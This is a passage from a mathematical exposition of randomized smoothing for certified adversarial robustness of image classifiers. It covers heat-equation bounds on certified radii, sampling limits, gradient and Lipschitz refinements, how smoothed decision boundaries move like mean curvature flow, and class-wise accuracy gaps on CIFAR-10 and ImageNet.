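| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

For scores close to 0.5, the probit bound is barely larger than the constant-slope bound. It matters for confident predictions, because it is the only one of the three bounds that grows without limit as confidence increases.

### An inequality from 1996

Mathematicians had the probit bound long before anyone used it for classifiers. Bouyrie (2017), in *Rigidity phenomenons for an infinite dimension diffusion operator*, restates a result from a 1996 paper by Dominique Bakry and Michel Ledoux. In flat space it is

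I(P_t F)² − (P_t I(F))² ≥ 2t‖∇P_t F‖₂²,

where I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The function I is the Gaussian isoperimetric profile. Among all sets that contain a share p of a standard Gaussian distribution, a half-space has the smallest boundary when we weight each piece of boundary by the Gaussian density, and I(p) is the size of that boundary.

Dropping the second term on the left gives ‖∇u‖₂ ≤ I(u)/σ. Since ∇u = φ(v)∇v and I(u) = φ(v), this is the same as ‖∇v‖₂ ≤ 1/σ. Bouyrie also interprets the bound in terms of the probit.

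We can prove the full inequality without looking for the highest point of anything. Split the diffusion time into s and t − s, let g = P_(t−s) F, and follow the quantity A(s) = P_s(I(g)) at a fixed input. At s = 0 it equals I(u), and at s = t it equals the average of I(F) over the noise. Because I·I″ = −1, differentiating gives

dA/ds = −P_s(‖∇g‖₂² / I(g)).

So A² falls at the rate 2 · P_s(I(g)) · P_s(‖∇g‖₂² / I(g)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least 2(P_s‖∇g‖₂)². Averaging over noise and taking gradients can be done in either order, so the average gradient is ∇u, and the average length of the gradients is at least ‖∇u‖₂. A² therefore falls at a rate of at least 2‖∇u‖₂² for a time t, which proves the inequality.

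*Sharp Gaussian Isoperimetry Along a Ricci Flow* (Koirala, 2026) uses the same ingredients in spaces whose curvature changes over time. The proof uses the substitution Φ⁻¹(u), Bochner's identity and I·I″ = −1 to derive the isoperimetric inequality itself. Half-spaces are again the extreme case.

### The proof by worst-case classifier

Cohen and colleagues derived the same radius differently, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Their proof compares the input x directly with one changed input x + δ. They assume only that the base classifier assigns at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x to class A. They then find which base classifier with that property assigns the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ to A.

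Each point z is more or less likely as a noisy copy of x + δ than as a noisy copy of x. The ratio of the two densities is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/2σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. To leave A with as little as possible after the move, we should give it the points where this ratio is lowest. These points form a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, A's share is

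Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the argument by rotating the space so that δ points along the first coordinate, then averaging the base score over the noise in all the others. This leaves a function of one variable. The only remaining step is to find the function with values between 0 and 1 whose average under the bell curve falls the most when the curve shifts.

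The Neyman–Pearson argument works for any noise whose density we know, while the heat equation is specific to Gaussian noise. But the heat equation gives a bound on the slope at every input, and we can use the terms we discarded in the derivation to see when the true radius is larger than the certified one.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. If p_A and p_B add up to at most 1, then for any change longer than R there is a base classifier with exactly those probabilities whose smoothed prediction differs after the change. An analysis based on the heat equation therefore can't guarantee a larger radius if it uses only these two probabilities.

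### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose 1% of the noisy copies of an input receive the wrong label. These errors are most dangerous when they fill a half-space on one side of the input, because moving in that direction brings the input closer to all of them at once. If the errors lie in different directions, moving towards some means moving away from others.

In the equation for w, this appears as the term −2|D²v|². The term is zero for a flat boundary, where v is a straight line, and w stays at 1/(2t). Wherever v bends, the term lowers the slope further. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

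Two examples show how far the certified radius can fall below the true robustness radius when the boundary is curved or divided. In both, σ = 0.5, the input is at the centre of the region for its class, and 99% of its noisy copies fall inside that region, so the certified radius is 1.16.

- If the region is a slab between two parallel flat boundaries, the boundaries are 1.29 away on either side, and the smoothed prediction changes after a move of about 1.29.
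- If the region is a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour picture, the smoothed prediction changes only after a move of about 6.8.

In the second example the errors lie in every direction, and any one move brings the input closer to only a few of them.

Soft scores leave slack for another reason. In Bakry and Ledoux's inequality, the term (P_t I(F))² is zero for a hard classifier because I(0) = I(1) = 0. If the base score takes intermediate values on a set of positive volume, the term is positive and the slope must be smaller. For instance, if the base score is a ramp Φ(x₁/0.5), smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives Φ(x₁/0.71), because variances add. An input with a smoothed score of 0.84 is then 0.71 from the boundary, but its certified radius is only 0.5.

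The formula for R does not include the number of dimensions, d. In the Neyman–Pearson proof, only the part of the noise that lies along δ affects the result. In the heat-equation proof, extra dimensions only add nonnegative terms to |D²v|², which cannot weaken the bound. But d can still affect the radius through p_A, which depends on how well the base classifier recognises noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise and therefore allow larger radii. At σ = 0.5, for example, the content of a 224-by-224 photograph is easier to make out than that of a 56-by-56 version.

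### Certifying with a finite number of samples

The formula depends on p_A, which we can only estimate. Cohen and colleagues guess the leading class from one set of noisy copies, then estimate its probability from a new set. Reusing the first set would bias the estimate upward, because the class may have led partly by luck.

The procedure calculates a lower limit for p_A from the 100,000 new copies by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of vote counts. If the limit is above one half, the procedure substitutes it for p_A in R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise it abstains. The chance that the limit exceeds the true p_A is at most the failure probability α, here 0.001. This bound applies to each input separately, so among 1,000 certified images we should expect at most about one radius that the method does not justify.

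Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for "stop sign". The observed share of 99% would give a radius of 1.16, but the lower limit is about 0.989, which gives 1.15. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the observed share is the same, but the limit falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. If all n copies vote for the same class, the best lower limit is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that the procedure can report is

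R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The ceiling applies even to a base classifier that gives every input the same label, although its true radius is infinite. By the same formula, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. When Cohen and colleagues plot the share of images with a certified radius of at least a given size, each curve drops suddenly to zero at this ceiling.

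The guarantee covers the exact smoothed classifier, while a deployed system predicts from a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to bring the leading score close to 0.5. The correct class would still be ahead, but the vote would often be too close to call, so the system would abstain.

Lipschitz-bounded networks, which are designed to limit how quickly their scores can change with the input, need no sampling. Brau and colleagues explain that such a network produces both a prediction and a guaranteed radius in a single pass, and that the guarantee has no failure probability.

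### Getting more from the samples

The procedure above assumes the worst case, in which every vote that the leading class did not receive went to a single rival. If the leading class has a score of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.15, the procedure abstains, although the formula with both scores gives a radius of 0.23 at σ = 0.5. Using both scores requires confidence bounds that hold for every class at once. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes (1,000 on ImageNet), which widens every interval.

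*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* proposes a compromise that uses a first batch of votes to merge the unlikely classes into one group. This usually leaves only three to five groups to divide α among. On ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies per image, the compromise worked nearly as well as the simple method at small distances and the full correction at large ones.

Averaging soft scores instead of votes requires a different confidence interval, because Clopper–Pearson applies only to counts. Hoeffding's inequality works for any scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't account for how much they vary. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) instead use Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter bound when the scores vary little. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive a score of 1, the largest radius that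 can be certified at α = 0.001 is about 2.5σ with Hoeffding's inequality and 3.6σ with Bernstein's. They also show that an L-Lipschitz base score has variance at most σ²L² under the noise, so a base classifier with gentler slopes (smaller L) needs fewer samples.

### Using the gradient to reduce the slack

Two groups asked in 2020 whether the slope of the smoothed score at x could be used to certify a radius larger than R. For a given score, only a half-space, whose boundary is flat, produces the steepest possible slope. A smaller measured slope rules out the half-space, so the radius must be larger than R. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) show in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that the slope-based radius equals R only when the classifier is linear.

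Levine and colleagues derived the largest radius guaranteed by the score and the length of its gradient. The worst case is now a slab, with errors on both sides of the input. For σ = 1, a score of 0.6 and a gradient of zero, their formula gives a radius of 0.68, compared with 0.25 from the score alone. The gain is much smaller for confident predictions. At σ = 0.5 and a score of 0.99, a zero gradient raises the radius only from 1.16 to 1.29, which is the true radius of the slab in the earlier example. The ball in that example also has a zero gradient at its centre, so its certificate would be 1.29 too, although its true radius is 6.8. The gradient does not distinguish errors in two opposite directions from errors in thousands of directions.

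Estimating the gradient also takes many samples, and in the method of Levine and colleagues the number grows in proportion to d. Even on images of handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, they saw no significant improvement with fewer than 10 million noisy copies per image. They therefore designed another test, dipole smoothing, for which the number of samples does not depend explicitly on d. It classifies both x + ε and x − ε for each draw of noise. If both copies receive the wrong label, the errors lie on opposite sides of x, and no single move can bring the input closer to both. With a million copies, the test gave modest gains on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, mostly for images whose radii were already small.

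Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that estimating every component of the gradient would take 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. They instead estimate only its length and its largest component, using 200,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. Their ℓ2 radii improved only marginally. The gains were larger for attacks that change only an image's red values, because the certified region extends further in some directions than in others.

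They also prove that higher-order derivatives could, in principle, remove the slack completely. A Gaussian-smoothed score equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all of its derivatives at x determine the score at every other input. We could then find the exact region in which the leading score stays above one half. Estimating even the first derivative takes a lot of computation, which suggests that this approach is far from practical.

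### Using the smoothness of the base classifier

The standard radius is also conservative because it allows for a base score that jumps from 0 to 1, while a neural network's scores change gradually. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* derives a larger radius for an L-Lipschitz base score, for which the worst case is a ramp of width 1/L instead of a jump. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, values chosen to match a network trained on noisy images, the ramp is about two standard deviations wide. At a score of 0.5, the paper's formula limits the slope of the probit to about 7.0, compared with the usual 1/σ of 8.3, so radii for scores just above 0.5 would be about 18% larger. The advantage disappears as the score approaches 1, because smoothing a ramp gives nearly the same result as smoothing a jump far from the transition.

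L is hard to find. For ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer network, the paper compares an estimate of the steepest slope near real images, found by searching for steep directions, with a guaranteed upper limit, found by multiplying the constants of all the layers.

| Noise level in training | Estimated local slope | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.12 | 27 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
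| 0.25 | 25 | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

The guaranteed limits are far too high to improve any radius. The estimates are low enough, but the search may have missed a steeper direction, so they give approximate radii rather than certificates. The two values are much closer for LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. After training at σ = 0.5, its estimate is 4.8 and its guaranteed limit is 6.

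The paper used LiResNet to test whether this slack explains why smoothed classifiers resist attacks well beyond their certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy computed from the approximate radii was closer to the accuracy under a 40-step attack than the accuracy computed from the standard radii was. But the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, and the paper acknowledges that this probably overstates the classifier's robustness. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from a weak attack rather than slack in the certificate.

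## How do decision regions move as the noise grows?

The robustness guarantee concerns the smoothed classifier's decision boundary, which usually differs from the base classifier's. As the noise increases, the smoothed boundary moves, and decision regions can shrink, grow, split or disappear. The heat equation gives the boundary's speed at every point.

### The speed of the boundary

With two classes, the boundary consists of the inputs where u = 1/2. Let x(t) be a point that stays on the boundary as the diffusion time t increases. Its score is always 1/2, so differentiating u(x(t), t) gives

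∂u/∂t + ∇u·x′(t) = 0.

Let ν be the unit vector that points straight out of the region where u is above 1/2. The score falls fastest in this direction, so ∇u = −‖∇u‖₂ν. The boundary's outward speed is V = x′(t)·ν, and the heat equation lets us replace ∂u/∂t with Δu:

V = Δu / ‖∇u‖₂.

The region expands where the score on its boundary is lower than the average around it, and contracts where the score is higher.

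We can split the Laplacian into the second derivative in the direction ν, which we call u_νν, and the second derivatives along the boundary. Since the score is constant on the boundary, the derivatives along it contribute only where the boundary bends. Their contribution is −H‖∇u‖₂, where H is the mean curvature, the sum of the boundary's d − 1 principal curvatures. These measure how sharply the boundary bends in d − 1 perpendicular directions, and they are positive where the region bulges outward. On a sphere of radius r each one is 1/r, so H = (d − 1)/r. The speed becomes

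V = u_νν/‖∇u‖₂ − H.

The term −H shrinks bulges and fills dents. We can also see this from the vote. If an input lies on the surface of a bulge, more than half of its noisy copies land outside the region, so the smoothed classifier assigns the input to the other class.

The term with u_νν depends on how the score changes across the boundary. For a hard classifier and small noise, the score follows the ramp Φ(s/σ), where s is the distance inside the boundary. The ramp is steepest where the score is 1/2, so its second derivative is zero there and V is close to −H. The boundary therefore moves inward by about Hσ²/2, which is 0.02 for a disc of radius 1 and σ = 0.2.

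The u_νν term can be large when a second boundary lies within a few σ of the first, or when the base classifier's scores are uneven. Suppose the base score is 0.6 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The smoothed score is then 0.6·Φ(s/σ), which reaches 1/2 only at 0.97σ inside the original boundary, so the region shrinks even though its boundary has no curvature.

With more than two classes, the boundary between classes A and B is where their scores are equal, and the same formula holds with the difference between the two scores in place of u.

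### Mean curvature flow

A surface that moves inward at a speed equal to its mean curvature at every point follows mean curvature flow:

V = −H.

Mean curvature flow describes how surfaces move under tension, such as the boundaries between crystal grains in a metal, and it reduces their area as quickly as possible. A variant appears in adversarial training, as Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) show in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*.

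Barry Merriman, James Bence and Stanley Osher found a simple way to approximate this flow in 1992. Their method gives every point inside a region a score of 1 and every point outside a score of 0, runs the heat equation for a short time, then keeps the points whose score is above 1/2. These points form a new region, and the method repeats the same steps on it. According to *Brakke's inequality for the thresholding scheme* (2017), the three wanted to avoid the numerical difficulties of an older method, which has to simulate a thin transition layer between two regions along with the regions themselves.

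*The thresholding scheme for mean curvature flow and de Giorgi's ideas* (2019) uses a version of the scheme in which each step averages over Gaussian noise of variance h, then applies a threshold of 1/2. One step is therefore the same as smoothing a two-class hard classifier with σ = √h.

*A diffusion driven curvature flow* (2016) credits Evans, Barles and Georgelin, Ishii and several others with proving that the scheme approaches mean curvature flow as the steps become shorter. Swartz and Yip also estimated the error in *Convergence of Diffusion Generated Motion to Motion by Mean Curvature* (2017). After one step of diffusion time h, the scheme's boundary is within a distance of order h^(3/2) of the true flow, and they note that a finer analysis improves this to h². Covering a fixed time takes about 1/h steps, so the total error goes to zero as h shrinks. Their proof applies only while the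 flow stays smooth.

Randomized smoothing takes one long step instead of many short ones, and the result can be very different. Each threshold in the scheme replaces the graded scores with a sharp jump at the boundary, which resets u_νν to almost zero. A single long smoothing has no such reset, so distant parts of the base classifier can affect the boundary.

A majority vote over labels of 0 and 1 gives their median. *Statistical exponential formulas for homogeneous diffusion* (2014) shows that repeatedly replacing a function's value with a local median leads to mean curvature flow, while using a local average instead leads to the heat equation. A smoothed classifier averages for the whole diffusion time and takes a majority vote only once, at the end.

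### A half-space, a slab and a ball

A half-space does not move, since its smoothed score Φ(x₁/σ) equals 1/2 at x₁ = 0 for every σ. Both terms in the formula for V are zero.

The two parallel flat boundaries of a slab also have zero curvature, so mean curvature flow would leave the slab in place, but smoothing removes it once the noise is large enough. For a slab of width w, the score is highest in the middle, where it equals 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1. This falls below 1/2 when w/(2σ) is less than Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674, so the slab vanishes when w is less than about 1.35σ. As with a single flat boundary, the number of dimensions makes no difference.

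The slab hardly changes until shortly before it disappears. A slab that starts 2 wide is still 2.00 wide at σ = 0.5 and 1.87 wide at σ = 1. It narrows to 0.95 at σ = 1.4 and is gone by σ = 1.49.

The Merriman–Bence–Osher scheme, by contrast, would keep this slab at its full width. Since variances add, the scheme could reach a total noise level of σ = 2 in 400 steps of σ = 0.1. In each step, the two boundaries are 20 standard deviations apart and have practically no effect on each other.

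For a ball of radius R, the score is highest at the centre. A noisy copy of the centre stays inside if its noise is shorter than R. The squared length of the noise, divided by σ², follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, χ²_d, so the ball vanishes at

σ = R / √(median of χ²_d).

Under mean curvature flow, the ball's radius satisfies dr/dt = −(d − 1)/r, so r² = R² − 2(d − 1)t. In terms of the noise level, this is r² = R² − (d − 1)σ², and the ball vanishes at σ = R/√(d − 1). For R = 1 in three dimensions, the ball vanishes at σ = 0.650 under smoothing and at σ = 0.707 under the flow. The table compares the radii at smaller noise levels.

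| Noise level σ | Radius after one smoothing | Radius under mean curvature flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.66 | ball gone | 0.36 |

In 50 dimensions the two vanishing points are 0.142 and 0.143. They are close because nearly all noise in high dimensions has a length close to σ√d and is almost perpendicular to any given direction. A noisy copy of an input at distance r from the centre therefore lands about √(r² + σ²d) from the centre. Setting this distance equal to R and solving for r gives almost the same radius as the flow.

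Smoothing removes a ball much more easily than a slab. At σ = 0.25, a slab survives if it is more than 0.34 wide, but a ball in the space of 224-by-224 photographs needs a radius of more than 97, the typical length of the noise. An island, a small patch where the base classifier gives a different answer from its surroundings, disappears for the same reason unless it is very large in almost every direction.

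The ball is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every convex region retreats at every point of its boundary, at any noise level, unless it is a half-space or fills all of space. This is because, for any point on the boundary, the whole region fits inside a half-space whose flat boundary passes through that point. The half-space would give the point a score of exactly 1/2, and the region is smaller, so it gives a lower score. If a region's complement is convex, the same argument shows that the region advances everywhere.

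### Splitting and merging

Gaussian smoothing never adds boundary points to a classifier on a line. As the noise grows, an interval can disappear or merge with another, but it cannot split in two. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) notes that smoothing also never increases the number of peaks and valleys in a one-dimensional signal.

In two or more dimensions, a region can split. Suppose two discs of radius 1 in the plane are joined by a long strip 0.5 wide. Halfway along the strip, the score falls from 0.60 at σ = 0.3 to 0.47 at σ = 0.4. The centres of the discs still have scores of about 0.96 at σ = 0.4, so one region has become two. Under mean curvature flow, by contrast, a region of the plane with a single smooth boundary curve stays in one piece until it shrinks to a point. In three or more dimensions, the flow can pinch off a narrow neck,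 and *Median filter method for mean curvature flow using a random Jacobi algorithm* (2024) notes that such singularities can develop even when the starting surface is smooth.

Smoothing can also create new peaks. Suppose a broad low hill is joined to a higher one by a narrow ridge that climbs all the way, so that only the higher hill has a peak. Smoothing lowers the narrow ridge faster than the broad hill, which leaves the low hill with its own peak. Lindeberg studies how such features change as an image becomes more blurred in *Behaviour of image structures in scale-space*. In two dimensions, a peak or valley typically appears or disappears together with a saddle point, which is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another. Bright patches can appear, vanish, merge or split.

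In any number of dimensions, smoothing a two-class classifier never creates a new region of one class in the middle of the other. Such a region could appear only if a peak rose through 1/2, and peaks never rise under the heat equation. Smoothing can, however, cut an existing region into pieces.

This restriction fails with more classes. Suppose five equal wedge-shaped regions meet at a point, each belonging to a different class. In each wedge, the base classifier gives a score of 0.8 to that wedge's class and 0.2 to a sixth class. At the meeting point, each of the five classes has a smoothed score of 0.8/5 = 0.16, while the sixth still has 0.2. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts the sixth class around that point, although the base classifier never predicts it.

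### Slight curvature in many directions

*Heating up decision boundaries* (2021) studies the shape of real decision boundaries, which are not spheres or slabs. It treats a boundary as a heat source and estimates how much heat it gives off in a given time. Near clean images, the boundaries were flattened, but large areas still had a small curvature.

Small curvatures can matter because H adds them up over d − 1 directions. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, give an example with ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs. They used an attack to find a nearby point on the base classifier's boundary, then continued in the same direction and reached the smoothed boundary about 4.0 further out. This is a large shift, since attacks on such networks often have lengths near 1.

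Even a barely curved boundary can move this far. At σ = 0.15, one of the noise levels in the experiments, the boundary would move by 4.0 if it were part of a sphere of radius 425 with the photograph's class on the outside. That radius is larger than the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture of this size, which is 388. The curvature in any one direction would be almost impossible to notice, but the movement depends on the sum of the curvatures over more than 150,000 directions.

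Maho and colleagues explain the shift in the same way, with an approximation from reliability engineering. If an input is at a distance βσ from the base classifier's boundary, the other class's score is roughly

Φ(−β) · ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ),

where the κᵢ are the signed principal curvatures, measured in units of 1/σ. Smoothing pushes the boundary away from images that lie in front of a dent in their own region, and towards images inside a bulge. The formula gives the right direction but is unreliable close to the boundary. At β = 0 it always gives 1/2, while the true score there depends on the curvature. Their example also involves only one image, and an attack looks for places where the other class comes unusually close, which are likely to be dents.

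### Bounded regions and cones

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) argues that shrinking decision regions make smoothed classifiers unfair to some classes. They call the shrinking of these regions the shrinking phenomenon and prove it for two kinds of region. A class can win the vote among c classes only if its score is at least 1/c, so they count every input with such a score as part of the class's smoothed region. This can only overestimate the region, so if the overestimate shrinks, the actual region does too.

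Their first result covers bounded regions. If the smallest ball around a region has radius R, the smallest ball around the smoothed region is smaller whenever

σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1)).

If the region is itself a ball, it vanishes completely by σ = R√(c/d).

Both thresholds are higher than necessary. With two classes, the first is R/√(d − 1), and a ball has already vanished at that noise level. With ten classes and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the second is 0.057R, but a direct calculation shows that the score at the centre drops below one half at 0.0180R and below one tenth at 0.0183R. The number of classes hardly matters in high dimensions, because the score at the centre falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a very narrow range of noise levels.

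The other results are about unbounded regions that fit inside a cone. A cone with a half-angle of 90° is a half-space, which does not move. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that with two classes the region retreats from the tip of any narrower cone once the noise is large enough. With more classes, they prove it for half-angles θ such that

tan θ < √((d − 1) / (2c·log(c − 1))).

This gives a limit of 83.2° for CIFAR-10, 75.2° for ImageNet and 76.7° for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes.

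When the region is exactly a cone, it retreats by a distance proportional to σ, because a cone looks the same at every magnification. For two classes, we can estimate this distance from the part of the noise perpendicular to the cone's axis, which has a length of about σ√(d − 1). At a depth a below the tip, the cone has a radius of a·tan θ, so most noisy copies stay inside only if a exceeds about σ√(d − 1)/tan θ. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the tip retreats by about 14 if θ is 45° and by 1.7 if θ is 83.2°. The theorem guarantees a retreat of at least 35% of these distances.

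The shrinking of decision regions also limits how much a higher noise level can increase the certified radius. At a fixed input inside a ball or a cone, the radius first grows with σ, then falls to zero as the smoothed classifier's boundary reaches the input. For a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions, the best certified radius is 84% of the distance to the base classifier's boundary when θ is 80°, but at most 49% when θ is 10°.

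Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) illustrate the cone result with a small experiment. They trained a network on points in the plane, with one class in a narrow wedge and the other in the rest of a disc. Smoothing at σ = 0.6 pulled the boundary back from the tip of the wedge, so the smoothed classifier misclassified the points there. Using less noise near the boundary and more elsewhere corrected some of these errors.

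Varying the noise in this way breaks the link with the heat equation, because the scores at different inputs come from different diffusion times. The usual certificate no longer applies either. Súkeník and colleagues derive a replacement, but it allows very little variation in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image with a leading score of 0.999, it cannot guarantee the same label at a nearby input if the noise level there is less than 95.3% of the image's own.

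### Accuracy class by class

Mohapatra and colleagues measured accuracy on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In one experiment, they smoothed a network trained only on clean images. In another, they trained the network on noisy images, using the same σ for training and smoothing. The table gives the accuracy on the worst and best classes.

| Noise level σ | Clean training: worst | Clean training: best | Noisy training: worst | Noisy training: best |
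|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 96% | – | – |
| 0.12 | 0% | 100% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 72% | 55% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 98% | 42% | 82% |
| 1.0 | – | – | 21% | 73% |

If a classifier is trained without noise, its smoothed version soon stops predicting most classes correctly as σ grows. At σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes have an accuracy of 0%. Accuracy declines similarly on ImageNet, where the median class accuracy falls from 78% at σ = 0 to 52% at σ = 0.12, 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.5. The best class still has an accuracy of 56% at σ = 0.5.

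Noisy training prevents this collapse but leaves a gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes, which widens from about 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.0. At σ = 3.0, accuracy is down to 41% for the best class and 1% for the worst. Despite this decline, the average certified radius of correctly classified images rises steadily from 0.34 to 1.80. If misclassified images are included with a radius of zero, the average peaks at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and falls to 0.32 at σ = 3.0.

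### How much of the gap is due to geometry?

The clean-training experiment is the better evidence for shrinking regions. The base classifier stays the same while the noise grows, so an image is lost only when a boundary moves past it. But Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure how compact or narrow any class's region was, so we can't check whether the most compact classes lost the most. The losses also may not depend on the shapes of the regions near real images. Nearly all noisy CIFAR-10 copies at σ = 0.25 are at a distance of about 14 from the original, in a part of the space that the network never saw in training. If the network happens to assign most of that part to one or two classes, the other classes will lose the vote regardless of shape.

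After noisy training, the theorem on bounded regions cannot explain the gap. All valid CIFAR-10 images fit inside a ball of radius 27.7, and any region confined to that ball vanishes by about σ = 0.5. But at σ = 1.0 even the worst class has 21% accuracy, so the regions of all ten classes must extend far beyond the valid images. The theorems on cones might still apply, but again nobody has measured whether the regions fit inside narrow cones.

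The training noise also changes the base classifier, and it can move the decision regions in the opposite direction. Mohapatra and colleagues give an example with data on a line. One class sits at a single point, with most of the other class to its left and a small remainder far to its right. As the training noise increases, the middle class's region, though bounded, grows until it covers the main group of the other class. When the data span a range from 0 to 1, this happens at a σ of about 0.7.

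The gap between the best and worst classes also depends on the details of training, even when σ is fixed. Standard noisy training uses one noisy copy of each image at a time. In an experiment at σ = 0.5, using 10 copies raised the accuracy of the worst class from 46% to 51%, and using 25 raised it to 52%. With 50 copies, the worst class fell to 0%, while the best class was at 87%.

Some classes may be harder to classify than others. Mohapatra and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest for cats and highest for cars and ships. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports the same pattern for smoothed classifiers, with high error rates for cats and dogs and low error rates for cars and ships. The pattern also appears there in adversarially trained networks, which do not average over Gaussian noise. Cats and dogs look alike, and noise probably hides the details that separate them long before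 it makes a ship hard to recognise. Even the best possible classifier of noisy images would then have an accuracy gap between classes that grows with σ.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tried to reduce the gap without changing the noise. They measured how often the smoothed classifier mistook each class for each other class, then trained the base classifier for ten more rounds with extra weight on the mistakes that contributed most to the overall pattern of confusion. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class rose from 14% to 20%, while overall certified accuracy barely changed, from 41.4% to 41.2%. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.25, the worst class rose from 32% to 42%, and overall accuracy stayed at 60%.

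If these gains are real, the size of the gap does not depend on the noise level alone, and further training can move the base classifier's boundaries to offset some of the shrinking. But Jin and colleagues tested only 50 images per class, so the rise from 14% to 20% amounts to three more images in the worst class, and the rise from 32% to 42% amounts to five.

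## Does training with noise or with attacks follow a similar equation?

Randomized smoothing adds noise when the classifier is used. Many networks are trained with noise or attacks only during training, and then classify each input in a single pass without averaging. Training changes the base classifier, so the heat equation does not necessarily describe the result. In several cases, however, the trained classifier follows a closely related equation with an extra term that depends on where the data lie.

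### Noise during training

Christopher Bishop proved the best-known result of this kind in 1995. Let F(x) be a network's score for one class, and let the label y be 1 if x belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. As Campbell and colleagues restate the theorem, minimizing the squared error on inputs with added Gaussian noise is equivalent, up to higher-order terms, to minimizing the average of

(F(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇F(x)‖₂²

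on clean inputs. The second term is a gradient penalty, which makes steep scores costly.

The proof is a Taylor expansion. With one input coordinate, the squared error averaged over the noise is

(F − y)² + σ²(F′)² + σ²(F − y)F″ + …

In *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, an earlier version of their work, Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) drop the third term without comment. The usual justification is that once the network fits well, F(x) is close to the average label at x, so F − y averages to nearly zero.

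This makes the two losses nearly equal at the best fit, but their minimizers still differ. Suppose the data are spread evenly and the class probability varies across input space as a sine wave of frequency ω. The best score under noisy training is the Gaussian average of that probability, which multiplies the wave's amplitude by exp(−σ²‖ω‖₂²/2). Minimizing the penalized loss multiplies it by 1/(1 + σ²‖ω‖₂²) instead. For weak noise, these factors are about 1 − σ²‖ω‖₂²/2 and 1 − σ²‖ω‖₂², so the penalty smooths about twice as much as the noise it is meant to replace, and we would have to halve it to get nearly the same function.

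For squared error, the average of (F(x + ε) − y)² over the noise is exactly (u − y)² plus the variance of F over the noisy copies of x, where u is the smoothed score. Noisy training therefore fits the smoothed score to the label and penalizes variation in F across the noisy copies. This explains why it prepares a base classifier so well for randomized smoothing.

It does not replace the averaging, though. Let p₁(x) be the density of inputs that belong to the class and ρ(x) the density of all inputs. Noise turns these into P_t p₁ and P_t ρ, and the best possible score for a noisy input is their ratio. Both densities solve the heat equation, so the ratio F satisfies

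∂F/∂t = ΔF + 2∇log(P_t ρ)·∇F.

The last term is a drift. A noisy input between a dense region and a sparse one probably came from the dense one, so its score is closer to the scores there.

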